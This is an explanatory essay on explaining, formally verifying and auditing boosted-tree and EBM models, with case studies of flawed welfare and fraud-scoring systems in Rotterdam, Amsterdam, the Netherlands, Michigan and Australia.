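Lenders in the United States must give rejected applicants the main reasons for a refusal, so it matters whether commercial tools can identify those reasons. FinRegLab, a nonprofit research center, tested this with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023) used credit bureau records of a representative sample of Americans from 2009 to 2017 to build four models: a logistic regression, a small neural network, an XGBoost model and a large neural network with hundreds of features. Seven companies then applied their own tools to these models, and the researchers added open-source tools, including SHAP.

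The researchers tested the tools on three legal tasks: giving reasons for a refusal, checking for unequal effects on protected groups, and checking how a model behaves when economic conditions change. For each task, they asked whether a tool reliably identified features related to the model's behavior, whether different tools identified the same features, and whether the information was useful for the task, for example in helping an applicant improve their chance of approval.

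Some tools gave reliable information even about the complex models, but no tool or technique was best across all the tasks. FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), an overview of the findings, advises lenders to choose a tool for the model and task and to use knowledge of the data to interpret its output. The findings are more favorable to feature importance than the small trees might suggest, since a tool can be useful on ordinary credit models even if someone can construct a case where it fails. The study's standard was also lower than the critics', because a feature can be related to a decision without being part of anything that guarantees it.

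Some feature descriptions were masked, so the companies could not use their knowledge of credit to judge whether a reason made sense. A real lender could, and might catch an absurd reason before sending it to an applicant. The companies also had every incentive to make their tools work well, whereas a lender with something to hide might not, and people can deliberately build models whose explanations mislead.

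Feature importance was much less useful for making a model fairer. Lenders have traditionally looked for the features that contribute most to a gap between groups, then removed or adjusted them. When the researchers tried this, the models became less accurate and barely fairer. Automated searches that generated many alternative models found some with smaller gaps and less loss of accuracy, probably because they could adjust many features together rather than one at a time. These searches did not need an explanation of the original model.

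## What can be proved about a boosted ensemble

To prove that certain facts guarantee a decision, an auditor has to cover every possible combination of the other facts, and most models have far too many combinations to run one by one. Boosted trees consist only of comparisons with fixed thresholds and one long sum, so a solver can check all the inputs together. A solver is a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetical conditions.

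### Turning trees into constraints

Each tree becomes an if-then-else expression. With r for respiratory rate, s for saturation and a for age, the hospital's model is:

- tree 1 = 1.4 if r ≥ 25, otherwise −0.4
- tree 2 = (0.9 if a ≥ 65, otherwise 0.3) if s < 94, otherwise −0.3
- tree 3 = (0.8 if s < 92, otherwise 0.2) if r ≥ 22, otherwise −0.2
- score = −1.5 + tree 1 + tree 2 + tree 3

The auditor then adds the opposite of the claim they want to prove. Suppose the claim is that the model flags everyone with a rate of at least 25. The auditor adds the conditions r ≥ 25 and score ≤ 0, and asks the solver for values of r, s and a that satisfy all the conditions. Here the solver would find a patient who disproves the claim, such as one with a rate of 25 and a saturation of 96. If the solver showed that no such patient existed, the claim would be proved. The solver always finishes on formulas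 of this kind, although it may take a long time. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (Kumar, 2026) uses this method on XGBoost models.

An integer program expresses the same model in variables that can only be 0 or 1. Each leaf and each threshold has a variable, and exactly one leaf variable per tree must be 1. Constraints on the threshold variables, such as "a rate of at least 25 is also at least 22", prevent the solver from combining leaves that no patient could reach together. The solver then searches for the lowest or highest possible score.

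Some claims are about pairs of people. To prove that age never changes a decision, the auditor includes the model twice, for two patients who differ only in age, and asks the solver for a pair in which the model flags only one. No such pair exists at the hospital's threshold of 0. At −0.3 the solver would find one, such as patients aged 70 and 50 who both have a rate of 23 and a saturation of 90. This kind of proof can also show that sex never decides a case, which a SHAP value of 0 for sex can't.

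### Deriving a sufficient reason

The patient aged 70 with a rate of 26 and a saturation of 93 scores 1.0. To find out which of these facts guarantee the flag, an auditor holds some of them fixed and looks for the lowest score possible when the others vary.

| Held fixed | Worst case for the rest | Lowest score | Flag guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate 26 | Saturation 94 or more | −0.2 | No |
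| Saturation 93 | Rate below 22, age under 65 | −1.8 | No |
| Rate 26, age 70 | Saturation 94 or more | −0.2 | No |
| Saturation 93, age 70 | Rate below 22 | −1.2 | No |
| Rate 26, saturation 93 | Age under 65 | +0.4 | Yes |

Rate alone is not enough, because a high saturation would bring the score down to −1.5 + 1.4 − 0.3 + 0.2 = −0.2. With saturation also fixed at 93, the score is lowest for a young patient, and it is still −1.5 + 1.4 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.4. The rate and saturation together are therefore a sufficient reason for the flag, whatever the patient's age. Under the hospital's written rule, a rate of 26 is a sufficient reason by itself, and a reader can see that without a solver.

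Every sufficient reason shares at least one feature with every contrastive explanation. Otherwise, someone could reverse the decision by changing only features outside the reason. Lowering this patient's rate would reverse the flag, and so would raising the saturation, so any sufficient reason for the flag must include both features.

The worst case is easy to find here because a low rate, a high saturation and a young age never raise the score in any tree. It would also be easy to find if every feature had a monotone constraint. In most boosted models, though, a change that lowers the score in one tree can raise it in another. Suppose one tree gives −0.5 to patients under 65 and +0.5 to everyone else, and a second tree does the reverse. Adding up each tree's lowest value gives −1, but every patient gets 0 because nobody can be in both age groups. The solver has to work out which leaves can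 occur together, and the number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of trees.

### Five questions about a decision

In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) studied how quickly this work grows in the worst case. They call a model interpretable if a computer can produce explanations of it efficiently, whether or not a person can read it. They compared a single decision tree with an ensemble on five questions.

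| Question about one decision | One tree | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Do these facts guarantee it? | P | coNP-complete |
| Could changing at most d features reverse it? | P | NP-complete |
| Does it have a sufficient reason with at most d features? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |
| With these facts fixed, what share of possible cases get the same decision? | P | #P-complete |
| What is a feature's Shapley value? | P | #P-hard |

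The entries are complexity classes, which group problems by difficulty. P contains problems whose solving time grows no faster than a fixed power of their size, so doubling the size might multiply the time by four or eight. In NP, a "yes" is quick to check once someone supplies an example. If changing two facts would reverse a claimant's decision, anyone can confirm this by running the altered record through the model. In coNP, a "no" is quick to check once someone supplies a counterexample. If the question is whether certain facts guarantee a flag, one patient who has those facts and gets no flag shows that they don't.

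"Complete" problems are the hardest in their class, and "hard" problems are at least as difficult as those. Nobody knows an algorithm that solves every NP-complete or coNP-complete problem quickly, and most computer scientists think that none exists. Σ₂ᴾ-complete problems are believed to be harder still. Even checking a proposed short sufficient reason is a coNP problem. #P is a class of counting problems. With the hospital patient's rate fixed at 26, 4 of the 6 combinations of saturation band and age group lead to a flag. These are easy to count, but a model with hundreds of features has too many combinations to check one by one.

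Bassan and colleagues prove that all five questions stay hard for ensembles even if every tree is limited to a constant size. In an adaptation of one of their constructions, the difficulty comes entirely from how the trees overlap. The boosted model starts at −0.5, and each tree adds 1 if a certain combination of three facts is present and 0 otherwise. The model therefore flags a person exactly when at least one of the combinations is present. Deciding whether it flags everyone means deciding whether every possible person has at least one of the combinations, which is a standard coNP-complete problem.

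The lowest score is therefore easy to find for models without such overlaps. If no two trees shared a feature, a single input could always reach every tree's lowest value, and an auditor could add those values up. The same is true of a model made only of single-feature curves, such as an EBM without pair tables.

Reducing the number of trees helps too. An algorithm can check every combination of leaves, of which there are at most m^k for k trees with m leaves each. The hospital's three trees have 18 combinations. Ten trees with eight leaves each have about a billion, which a computer can check, but 100 such trees have about 2 × 10^90, which is too many. Bassan and colleagues show that four of the five questions are tractable in this sense when the number of trees is small and fixed. The exception is finding the smallest sufficient reason, which is NP-complete even for one tree, although a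 reason from which no feature can be dropped is easier to find.

They therefore recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones for people who want explanations. But many shallow trees can be better for human readers, because any number of trees of depth 1 or 2 can be rewritten as curves and tables.

### Why TreeSHAP is fast anyway

The last row of the table does not contradict the everyday use of TreeSHAP, which computes exact Shapley values for large boosted models in a fraction of a second, because the two results are about different outputs. Bassan and colleagues define Shapley values for the class the ensemble chooses, after the threshold is applied to the sum of the trees' outputs, while TreeSHAP computes them for the score, which is the sum before the threshold.

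TreeSHAP can process the trees one at a time because the score is the sum of their outputs. According to *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022), its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the model and the number of reference cases. The trees can't be processed separately when a threshold turns the score into a flag. The hospital's tree 1 adds 1.4 for a high rate, but whether that produces a flag depends on the other two trees.

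In *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) prove that Shapley values are tractable for models such as XGBoost when the output is a number, but intractable when it is a class. The class version is NP-hard even with a single reference case. They also point out that the conditional version of SHAP is NP-hard even for a single decision tree when the correlations between features come from a dataset. Path-dependent TreeSHAP is fast because it only estimates those conditional values, and its estimates are biased.

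An auditor can still compute the class version by brute force if the applicant differs from the reference person in only a few ways. Ten differences require 1,024 runs of the model, and forty would require about a trillion.

### What solvers manage on real models

Hardness results describe the worst models of a given size, and trained models may be much easier to analyze. Researchers have tested this for a decade. Kumar reports that Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph began in 2016 with an integer program that found the best way to alter an input so that a tree ensemble misclassifies it. In 2019, Chen and colleagues sped up such checks, and Ignatiev and colleagues used solvers to compute sufficient reasons. Devos and colleagues introduced Veritas, a general verification tool for tree ensembles, in 2021. Audemard and colleagues computed sufficient reasons for boosted trees in 2023. According to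 Bassan and colleagues, Audemard's group also extended to boosted trees a proof that finding a reason without redundant features is hard in the worst case.

*On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) describes exact checks of decision trees as computationally demanding but generally possible, unlike those of state-of-the-art neural networks. By 2026, Varshney and colleagues could test whether small changes to chosen features flip a decision in ensembles of 800 trees. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (2026) counts the regions of inputs where these flips happen, so an auditor can tell an isolated oddity from a widespread fault.

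Kumar's own study is about lateral spreading, in which an earthquake makes the ground slide sideways. The main XGBoost model, trained on 7,291 sites in Christchurch, New Zealand, has four features, 100 trees and 2,380 leaves. Kumar wrote down four requirements that an engineer might impose, and the solver found that the model violated all four, taking less than a second for each. One requirement was that the model should never predict spreading at a site that has weak shaking and is more than 2.5 kilometers from the nearest free face, such as a river bank. The solver found a violation of this requirement in 0.19 seconds. Kumar also ran the model on a grid of 1.6 billion points, which took about three minutes and found no violations, because they lie in a strip five meters wide.

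Some proofs took much longer. Kumar retrained the model with monotone constraints and then proved that stronger shaking never lowers its score. The proof took 480 seconds with two copies of the model in one formula. Checking the 100 trees one at a time took 0.6 seconds in total and was just as conclusive. The slowest query took 1,331 seconds and was on an EBM. An EBM is easier for people to read than a boosted ensemble, but it can be harder for a solver to check. The six pair tables in this one alone turned into about 23,400 branches.

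### Reasons for predictions of sudden death

Chagas, Viana and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable XAI Explanations in Sudden Cardiac Death Prediction for Chagas Cardiomyopathy*, computed sufficient reasons for an XGBoost model that predicts which patients with Chagas disease will die suddenly. The disease is a parasitic infection that can damage the heart. The data cover 120 patients of a hospital in Rio de Janeiro, 19 of whom died suddenly.

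For each patient, the program starts with all 20 features fixed at the patient's values. It frees them one at a time, using the solver to check whether the prediction could now change. If it could, the program fixes that feature again; otherwise, the feature stays free. The features still fixed at the end form a sufficient reason from which none can be dropped. The researchers compared these reasons with those of Anchors and LIME, two popular methods that estimate explanations by sampling. They kept the features in each reason fixed, varied the others at random 100 times, and counted how often the prediction stayed the same.

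| Method | Features per reason, low / high risk | Prediction unchanged, low / high risk | Seconds, low / high risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver | 6.3 / 3.9 | 100% / 100% | 0.38 / 0.32 |
| Anchors | 2.0 / 3.6 | 84.7% / 74.3% | 0.88 / 0.88 |
| LIME | 10 / 10 | 98.8% / 97.8% | 0.05 / 0.06 |

The solver scores 100 percent by construction, so the test mainly confirms that the researchers translated the model correctly. The Anchors results are more informative. A doctor who used one of its short reasons for a high-risk prediction would be relying on one that failed in about a quarter of the variations, although some of those variations may describe patients who could not exist.

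The solver's reasons also differ from XGBoost's ranking of feature importance. One measurement of the left ventricle ranked only ninth but appeared in 114 of the 120 reasons. The program tries to free the least important features first, so this measurement had to stay in those reasons even while the eight features ranked above it were still fixed.

These reasons guarantee the prediction only for exact values, which limits their practical use. One high-risk patient's reason consists of two heart measurements and a count of 11,094 abnormal heartbeats, and the doctor can't tell from it whether 10,000 would have been enough. For the hospital patient, "a rate of at least 25 and a saturation below 94" is more useful than "a rate of 26 and a saturation of 93", but finding such ranges takes further queries.

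### Proving that an applicant has recourse

A rejected applicant may care more about what they could change than about the reason for the rejection. Verifying that a suggested change would reverse the decision is easy. Showing that no feasible change would do so is harder, as is training a model so that most people have a feasible change available.

*CERBO* (Hossain, Fuad and colleagues, 2026) addresses the training problem. The lender states how much effort is reasonable and what share of rejected people should have recourse, and the algorithm adjusts each new tree to reach that share. To track its progress, the algorithm needs a quick way to prove that a person has recourse.

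Suppose a lender's model has two trees and a starting value of 0. The first tree gives +2 if an applicant's debt is low and −1 otherwise. The second gives +2 if their income is high and −1 otherwise. An applicant with high debt and a low income scores −2 and is rejected, but could change one of these, though not both. An earlier method, RABIT, adds up the lowest value the applicant could reach in each tree, which gives −2. It can never prove that a rejected person has recourse, because doing nothing is always an option and leaves them rejected. CERBO instead picks a branch in each tree in turn, and each choice limits which branches can be reached in later trees. In the first tree it picks low debt, for +2. The applicant can't then raise their income as well, so the second tree gives −1. The total is +1, which proves that paying down the debt would reverse the decision.

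This check takes about 1 or 2 milliseconds per person on most of the datasets, and it works on models the lender trained in some other way. On XGBoost and LightGBM models with up to 1,000 trees, it took a median of 7.8 milliseconds. A positive result is always right, but a negative one is inconclusive because a different choice of branches might have succeeded. An integer program gives a definite answer either way, in 0.9 to 4.1 seconds per person. Hossain and colleagues ran it on 35,009 rejected people, using models with 100 trees, and it finished within 20 seconds for all but one. On CERBO's models, 79 percent of these people had recourse. An ordinary search found it for 77 percent, and the quick check proved it for 57 percent.

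Training for recourse gave it to far more applicants with little loss of accuracy. On home-equity credit data, with changes limited to ten percentile points in total, XGBoost was 72.8 percent accurate, and the search found recourse within that limit for 9 percent of rejected applicants. CERBO was 71.9 percent accurate, and the search found recourse for 91 percent. A lender can also test a model on a fresh sample and promise a minimum rate of recourse for future applicants from the same population. That promise covers the overall rate, so it doesn't assure any one applicant of recourse, and the rate may be lower for some groups.

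Worst-case hardness is therefore a weak objection to auditing boosted models with a few dozen features. It is a more serious objection for Rotterdam's model, which had 315 inputs, compared with 4 in Kumar's study, 20 in the Chagas model and at most 51 in CERBO's tests. Kumar expects models with many features to need approximations. An auditor could try a solver on such a model but should not promise an answer.

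### What a proof leaves open

A solver proves only the statement it is given, which may not be the one that matters. Hossain and colleagues encountered this problem with American census data. By RABIT's measure, raising a person's capital gains from $0 to $1 took almost no effort, so CERBO appeared to give recourse to nearly everyone. The researchers rightly refused to count the result. Even with a sensible measure, they note, a change that reverses a decision need not improve the outcome that the model predicts. A loan applicant might reverse the model's decision without becoming more likely to repay. Similarly, a model whose decisions provably never depend on sex could still disadvantage women through gaps in employment.

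Kumar's requirements also deserve some doubt. The EBM's accuracy dropped from 80.1 to 70.5 percent when its score was not allowed to fall as shaking increased. Always predicting "no spreading" would be right for 58 percent of sites. A drop that large suggests that some strongly shaken places in Christchurch spread less, perhaps because of their soil, which was not among the four features. The requirement may still be right for the next earthquake, but engineers would have to judge that. None of the 33 models that Kumar trained both exceeded 80 percent accuracy and met all four requirements.

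Solvers also check inputs that could never occur. This doesn't weaken a proof, since a claim that holds for all inputs also holds for real patients. A counterexample, though, may be an impossible patient, and a sufficient reason may be longer than necessary. The Chagas model uses a standard risk score twice, as points and as a yes-or-no category for low risk. The researchers' formulas don't link the two, so the solver can include a patient with a high score in the low-risk category, and may keep a feature in the reason only because that patient would otherwise be a counterexample. Adding the link would prevent this. But clerks do mistype records, and the model scores impossible records like any others, so a hospital may want the solver to check some of them.

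The formula must also match the software. XGBoost rounds numbers to 32 bits and stores the starting value apart from the trees, and Kumar had to reproduce both details. An auditor can confirm a counterexample by running the model on it, but can't check a proof that none exists this way. The formulas in Kumar's study and the Chagas study give every feature a numerical value, so their guarantees don't cover a patient with no saturation measurement. A hospital would also have to encode the default branches for missing data.

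Finally, the usefulness of a proof about a model depends on the data used to train the model. Chagas and colleagues reported 95 percent accuracy from cross-validation, but then trained the final model on all 120 patients, so none were left to test it on. The training data included only 19 cases of sudden death. The solver can prove that three measurements guarantee a high-risk prediction, but researchers would have to follow new patients to find out whether people with those measurements are in danger.

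## What happened in two learned and three rule-based welfare systems

Journalists, lawyers and public inquiries have investigated how five welfare systems treated the people they flagged. Two of the systems used decision boundaries learned from data, and three used written rules.

| System | In use | What set the boundary | What a flag led to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotterdam's fraud model | 2017–2021 | 500 boosted trees | Investigation |
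| Amsterdam's Smart Check | 2023 pilot | An EBM with 15 features | Investigation |
| Dutch fraud scorecard | About two decades, nationally until 2020 | Hand-set weights in a spreadsheet | Extra checks and home visits |
| Michigan's MiDAS | 2013–2015 for automatic decisions | Programmed rules | Repayment and a penalty |
| Australia's Robodebt | 2015–2019 | Averaged annual income | Repayment, often with a fee |

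These five systems are well known because they went wrong, and systems that treat people well seldom attract an inquiry. The cases are therefore no basis for judging whether learned models or written rules fail more often, but they are more useful for working out where the faults lay and how people found them.

### Rotterdam's boosted trees

Rotterdam built its model with the consultancy Accenture and trained it on welfare recipients the city had already investigated. Each record was labelled "fraud" or "no fraud", and "fraud" included honest mistakes as well as cheating. On average, the city investigated about 1,000 people a year from the top of its ranked list. Some only had to send in bank statements. Others had their homes searched by investigators, who reportedly sifted through laundry and counted toothbrushes.

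The reporters made more than 100 freedom of information requests in a dozen countries, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023). Rotterdam first gave them the source code, a list of features with their importance, performance evaluations and the handbook for its data scientists. It later handed over the trained model when it faced possible court action. Citing privacy, it refused to release the training data and sent a chart of each feature instead, but the file behind the charts contained the real records, without names or postcodes. The city admitted its mistake and asked the reporters to delete the data, which they had decided to keep until they published.

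Before running anything, the reporters learned about the system's features and training data. According to Lighthouse Reports, the features included case workers' comments on people's physical appearance. In the city's own evaluation, age was the most important feature, nearly three times as important as the next. Yet the training data had only 52 people under 27, when a representative set of that size would have had about 880. Many recipients had the language code 0, and the city could not explain what it meant. Rotterdam's Court of Audit had also examined the features and warned that using fluency in Dutch could lead to unwanted discrimination.

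The code contained a script for checking whether people of a particular gender, age, district or relationship status were overrepresented in the top 10 percent. The city could have run the script from 2017, but the handbook didn't mention it, and the city confirmed that nobody had used it. Rotterdam says it suspended the model in 2021 because similar internal assessments found bias that it couldn't remove.

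None of these documents showed how much a trait affected someone's score. To measure this, the reporters first used the model to score the training records unchanged and compared groups, such as parents and people without children. Then they made copies of the records, changed one trait for everyone, and scored each copy. For gender, they made everyone a man in one copy and a woman in the other, so any difference between a person's two scores came from gender alone. Some features had to change together because, for example, a childless person can't have two children. The reporters found more than 130 such dependencies.

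| Comparison | Actual groups | Only this trait changed |
|---|---|---|
| Parents' presence in the top 10 percent, where 1 is proportional | 1.7 | 1.09 (one child) |
| Women's average score minus men's | 0.01 | Almost 0.02 |
| Chance of a flag for people who had not passed the Dutch requirement, relative to those who had | Almost 2 times | More than 1.5 times |

Having a child explained only a small part of the difference in scores between parents and other people. Most of the difference came from features that tend to go with parenthood, such as a past relationship. Being a woman raised a person's score, but women also had other traits that lowered it, so a simple comparison of men and women showed only about half of the effect of being a woman.

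The largest differences came from changing several features together. When the reporters changed everyone's Dutch from strong to poor, 2.22 times as many people passed the threshold. When they changed everyone's record to that of a migrant mother, more than 26 percent passed, over five times the share when everyone was a single Dutch man. Changing age alone moved the average score from 0.45 to 0.559. The city had already ranked age as the most important feature, but these runs were needed to measure how much higher young people scored.

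Some of the altered records described people who could hardly exist, such as a parent well over 60 with a small child. The reporters repeated the tests on synthetic records and mostly got similar results. More seriously, the city withheld the labels, so nobody outside could check whether the model was wrong more often about women or migrants. If young people did break the rules more often, even an accurate model would give them higher scores. The training records alone couldn't show whether they did, because many people were in them as a result of anonymous tips or campaigns aimed at one group, such as all young men on welfare in a neighborhood.

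The model wasn't very accurate. The city found it only 50 percent better than picking people at random. Random checks had found rule breaches in about 21 percent of recipients, so if the 50 percent refers to the hit rate, roughly 68 of every 100 people the model picked had broken no rules. The AI ethicist Margaret Mitchell compared its correct flags with its false ones and called the result "essentially random guessing".

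Rotterdam accepted the findings. It had changed the model's features four times before giving up, and it now agrees that the language features were an unacceptable stand-in for migrant background. Annemarie de Rotte, its director of income, answered the reporters for the city. People the model selected could not get a meaningful explanation of why.

### Amsterdam's readable model

Amsterdam tried to do better with Smart Check, which scored new welfare applications and marked those above 0.56 as worth investigating. Because it was an EBM, staff could plot the effect of each of its 15 features, which did not include gender, nationality or ethnic background. The city assessed the system's effects on privacy and human rights and published a description of it in the national register. According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, one employee checked whether a flagged application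 needed investigating, a second investigated it, and a third in another department made the decision.

The city also chose a definition of fairness. It wanted the same share of every group to face an investigation for no good reason:

share wrongly flagged = people wrongly flagged / everyone in the group

Lighthouse Reports calculated this and three other measures for the original model.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
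|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of everyone | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of everyone | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of people with nothing to investigate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of people flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The first three measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants. The last suggests the opposite, since a flag was more likely to be wrong if the applicant was Dutch. No adjustment could have made all four measures equal across the two groups unless it eliminated false alarms. If the model flagged the same share of both groups and its flags were equally reliable, it would wrongly flag the same share of each group. But the third measure divides that share by the proportion of the group with nothing to investigate, which the figures imply was about 53 percent among Dutch applicants and 40 percent among the others. The third measure would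 therefore still differ.

The city tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts rechecked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30 percent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one.

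To correct this, the city retrained the model on past cases, giving more weight to Western applicants who had merited investigation and to non-Western applicants who had not, and less weight to everyone else. The retrained model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. But the change widened the gap between full-time parents, who had already been more likely to be wrongly flagged, and other people. It also widened the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong.

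The city then piloted the model on all new applications for about three months in the summer of 2023. This time women were 22 percent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants. The case workers' decisions before the pilot had been biased against the same two groups. Because the model completely replaced their screening during the pilot, the city had no current human decisions to compare it with.

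Amsterdam had wanted to carry out fewer investigations with a higher success rate. Instead, the number of investigations rose, and they were hardly more likely than before to find an application that warranted investigation. In November 2023 the city announced it would shelve the project.

The threshold probably explains the extra investigations. More than half of the training cases had merited investigation, but the old process had flagged only about 7 percent of people. A model trained on so many positive cases gives ordinary applicants scores that are too high. If half the training cases and 7 percent of ordinary applicants were positive, and the two groups were otherwise alike, a score of 0.56 would mean a true probability of about 9 percent. Around half of Rotterdam's training records also contained breaches, but the city ranked people and took the top 10 percent, so inflated scores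 did not lead to more investigations. Amsterdam could have raised its threshold. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, though chance may have contributed in such a short pilot.

All these figures came from checking cases and counting errors by group, not from the EBM's plots. The plots might have helped the city find which features disadvantaged non-Western applicants, much as Bin Tareaf and colleagues traced a gap between men and women in their heart attack model. But the city dealt with the bias by retraining, which it could have done with XGBoost too. A boosted model's file also lists its features, so nobody needed an EBM to see that nationality was not an input.

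Outsiders got good but incomplete access to Smart Check. The city promptly released the code and documents on request. Privacy law prevented it from releasing applicants' records, so the reporters designed tests, and the city ran them and sent back totals for eight ways of grouping people. This took eight months, and the reporters had to place some trust in the city. The city couldn't recreate its original division into training and test data, and some totals differed from its published bias report by more than rounding could explain. The reporters saw no sign that anyone had altered the figures.

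The register entry dates from before the city knew the pilot's results. In September 2025, nearly two years after the city shelved the project, the entry still described the model as treating groups more equally than existing practice and choosing cases better than staff. It did list the system as out of use, but someone relying on the documentation alone would think that Amsterdam had abandoned a system that worked.

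### The Dutch fraud scorecard

The fraud scorecard was much simpler than either model. It was a spreadsheet and a short program that added up weights for facts about a person, such as whether they drove a taxi, whether they lived in a low-income neighborhood and their level of education. The Dutch employment agency UWV made it available nationally more than 20 years ago, and over 100 municipalities used it. Some municipalities treated people with high scores very differently from people with low scores, and made unannounced home visits to those with high scores.

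Anyone who had the spreadsheet could follow the whole calculation, but no outside body checked whether high scores correlated with fraud. Lighthouse Reports found no scientific evidence for the choice of factors or their weights. Some entries, such as "risk neighborhood", were open to interpretation, so two case workers could give the same person different scores.

There are no outcomes for the people the card scored, so nobody can say whether it did better or worse than chance, and the evidence doesn't support the reporters' claim that the scoring was random. The agencies that used the card sent investigators to people's homes based on its scores without knowing whether it did better than chance.

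The reporters needed four months of freedom of information requests to get the card and confirm that some municipalities still used its calculation. They then rebuilt the card as a web page where anyone could enter their details. Tamara, a young woman in Horst aan de Maas who had been through frequent checks and home visits, filled it in and got a high score, partly because of her debts. The reporters couldn't confirm the score her municipality had given her, but her treatment closely matched its procedure for high scores.

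The reporters' partners also found the people who had developed the card. Being able to identify the developers did little to help claimants, because no recorded evidence supported the developers' choices and claimants had never seen the card.

Officials withdrew the card nationally in 2020. Their internal emails show they worried about how it would look after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had pursued parents who received benefits. At least five municipalities near Utrecht kept using the same weights in a separate program called DPS-Matrix. After the reporters contacted them, four municipalities said they would stop.

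### MiDAS in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency launched MiDAS in October 2013 to replace a 30-year-old computer system and about a third of the agency's staff. Charette reports in *Michigan’s MiDAS Unemployment System* that the number of people suspected of fraud soon rose to about five times the old average. The software made many of these accusations without human review. People found guilty had to pay a penalty of 400 percent of the disputed amount, which the state could take from their wages and tax refunds.

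Three error rates for MiDAS are in circulation, and they describe different cases.

| Review | Cases | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First state review, late 2016 | Some of 53,633 flagged cases | 93% |
| Later review, decided by software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Later review, some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

The 93 percent figure comes from a partial review, as Michigan Public's *State review* reported at the time, and the cases in it may not have been typical of the rest. The later review covered many more cases and is the better guide to the whole period. It found that the software wrongly accused about 34,200 people by itself and about 9,900 more in cases where staff were involved. Together, these made up 70 percent of all the accusations. Many accounts still give 93 percent as the error rate of the whole system.

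Staff may have handled different kinds of cases, so the drop from 85 to 44 percent does not prove that human review halved the error rate. Even if it did, an agency that wrongly accuses 44 of every 100 people needs more than human review.

Nobody outside the agency knows exactly what the boundary was. Some findings apparently relied on missing or corrupt data, and the system accused some people who had never received unemployment benefits. It also sent notices that were almost certain to lead some innocent people to admit fraud by accident. The agency has refused to explain what went wrong, so outsiders can't tell how much of the damage came from bad rules and how much from bad records.

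Lawyers found the problem when appeals surged and case after case collapsed. Carr reports in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* that when the lawyers asked for the evidence behind the accusations, neither the agency nor the state could produce any. Years later, Tony Paris, a lawyer for some of the claimants, was still unsure whether he had seen "the formal algorithm", Feathers reports in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*. In 2021, more than 30 legislators sponsored a bill to have an independent expert audit the source code, but it never got out of committee.

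The agency stopped issuing fully automated fraud findings in the late summer of 2015, under pressure from the federal government and a lawsuit. It apologized in January 2017. It also fought a class action over the damage, which a state appeals court dismissed that July because the claimants had missed a deadline. The case eventually ended in a $20 million settlement, which a court approved in January 2024. The settlement covered about 3,000 people, some of whom had lost their homes to foreclosure or gone bankrupt. An equal split would give each person about $6,700.

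### How Robodebt averaged people's income

Australia's Robodebt used a rule that can be stated in one sentence. If tax records showed more income than a welfare recipient had declared, and the recipient did not explain the difference, the software spread the income evenly over the period of employment and calculated the benefits the person should have received. The inquiry into Robodebt described it as "a system of business rules" that could not depart from its set actions, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*.

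For example, a person earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses the job, and earns nothing for the next 13. They claim a benefit only after losing the job and correctly report no income. Their annual income is $26,000, and dividing it by 26 gives $1,000 a fortnight.

| | Fortnights 1–13 | Fortnights 14–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | $2,000 | $0 |
| Income after averaging | $1,000 | $1,000 |
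| Benefit claimed | No | Yes |

Suppose, with invented rates, that the full benefit is $600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $200. The person was entitled to the full $600. On the averaged income, the benefit would be only $200, so the software calculates an overpayment of $400 in each of 13 fortnights, or $5,200 in total. A 10 percent recovery fee brings the debt to $5,720, although the person owes nothing.

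Averaging the income over only the 13 fortnights the person worked would have given the right answer, but employers didn't have to report employment dates more precisely than the tax year. *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system*, a report by the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman (Glenn, 2017), describes a woman who left a job in November 2010 and then claimed a benefit. Tax records showed her in that job for the whole year, and she received a debt notice for $5,874.53. The department later reduced the debt to zero.

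Averaging can also miss real debts. With the same invented rates, someone who received the benefit all year and earned an undeclared $300 a fortnight for half the year would owe $650. Their income averages $150 a fortnight, below the $200 limit, so the software would find no debt. The department told Glenn that it had never modeled how many debts would be too high or too low.

The rule was worst for people with irregular work, who are also the most likely to need a benefit for part of the year. Students were especially exposed because the Australian tax year does not match the academic year, according to an expert report for the inquiry (Austaxpolicy).

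### How the government kept Robodebt going

Before Robodebt, the department that paid benefits chose about 20,000 of the most suspicious mismatches a year for staff to investigate, and staff could ask employers for details. Under Robodebt, it expected to handle about 783,000 cases in 2016–17 and left recipients to find the evidence. Many no longer had payslips from up to five years earlier, and the department's website had told people to keep them for only six months.

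Some people never got the first letter because it went to an old address. Others correctly confirmed their annual income online, without knowing that the software would then average it. By January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76 percent of those in the online scheme, had debts calculated by averaging. The debt notices did not explain the calculation.

Lawyers in the department responsible for welfare policy warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging might not be lawful, because the law based benefits on what a person actually earned in each fortnight. A memo to ministers in February 2015 said that the law would have to change. Cabinet approved a March proposal that did not mention averaging and said no new legislation was necessary.

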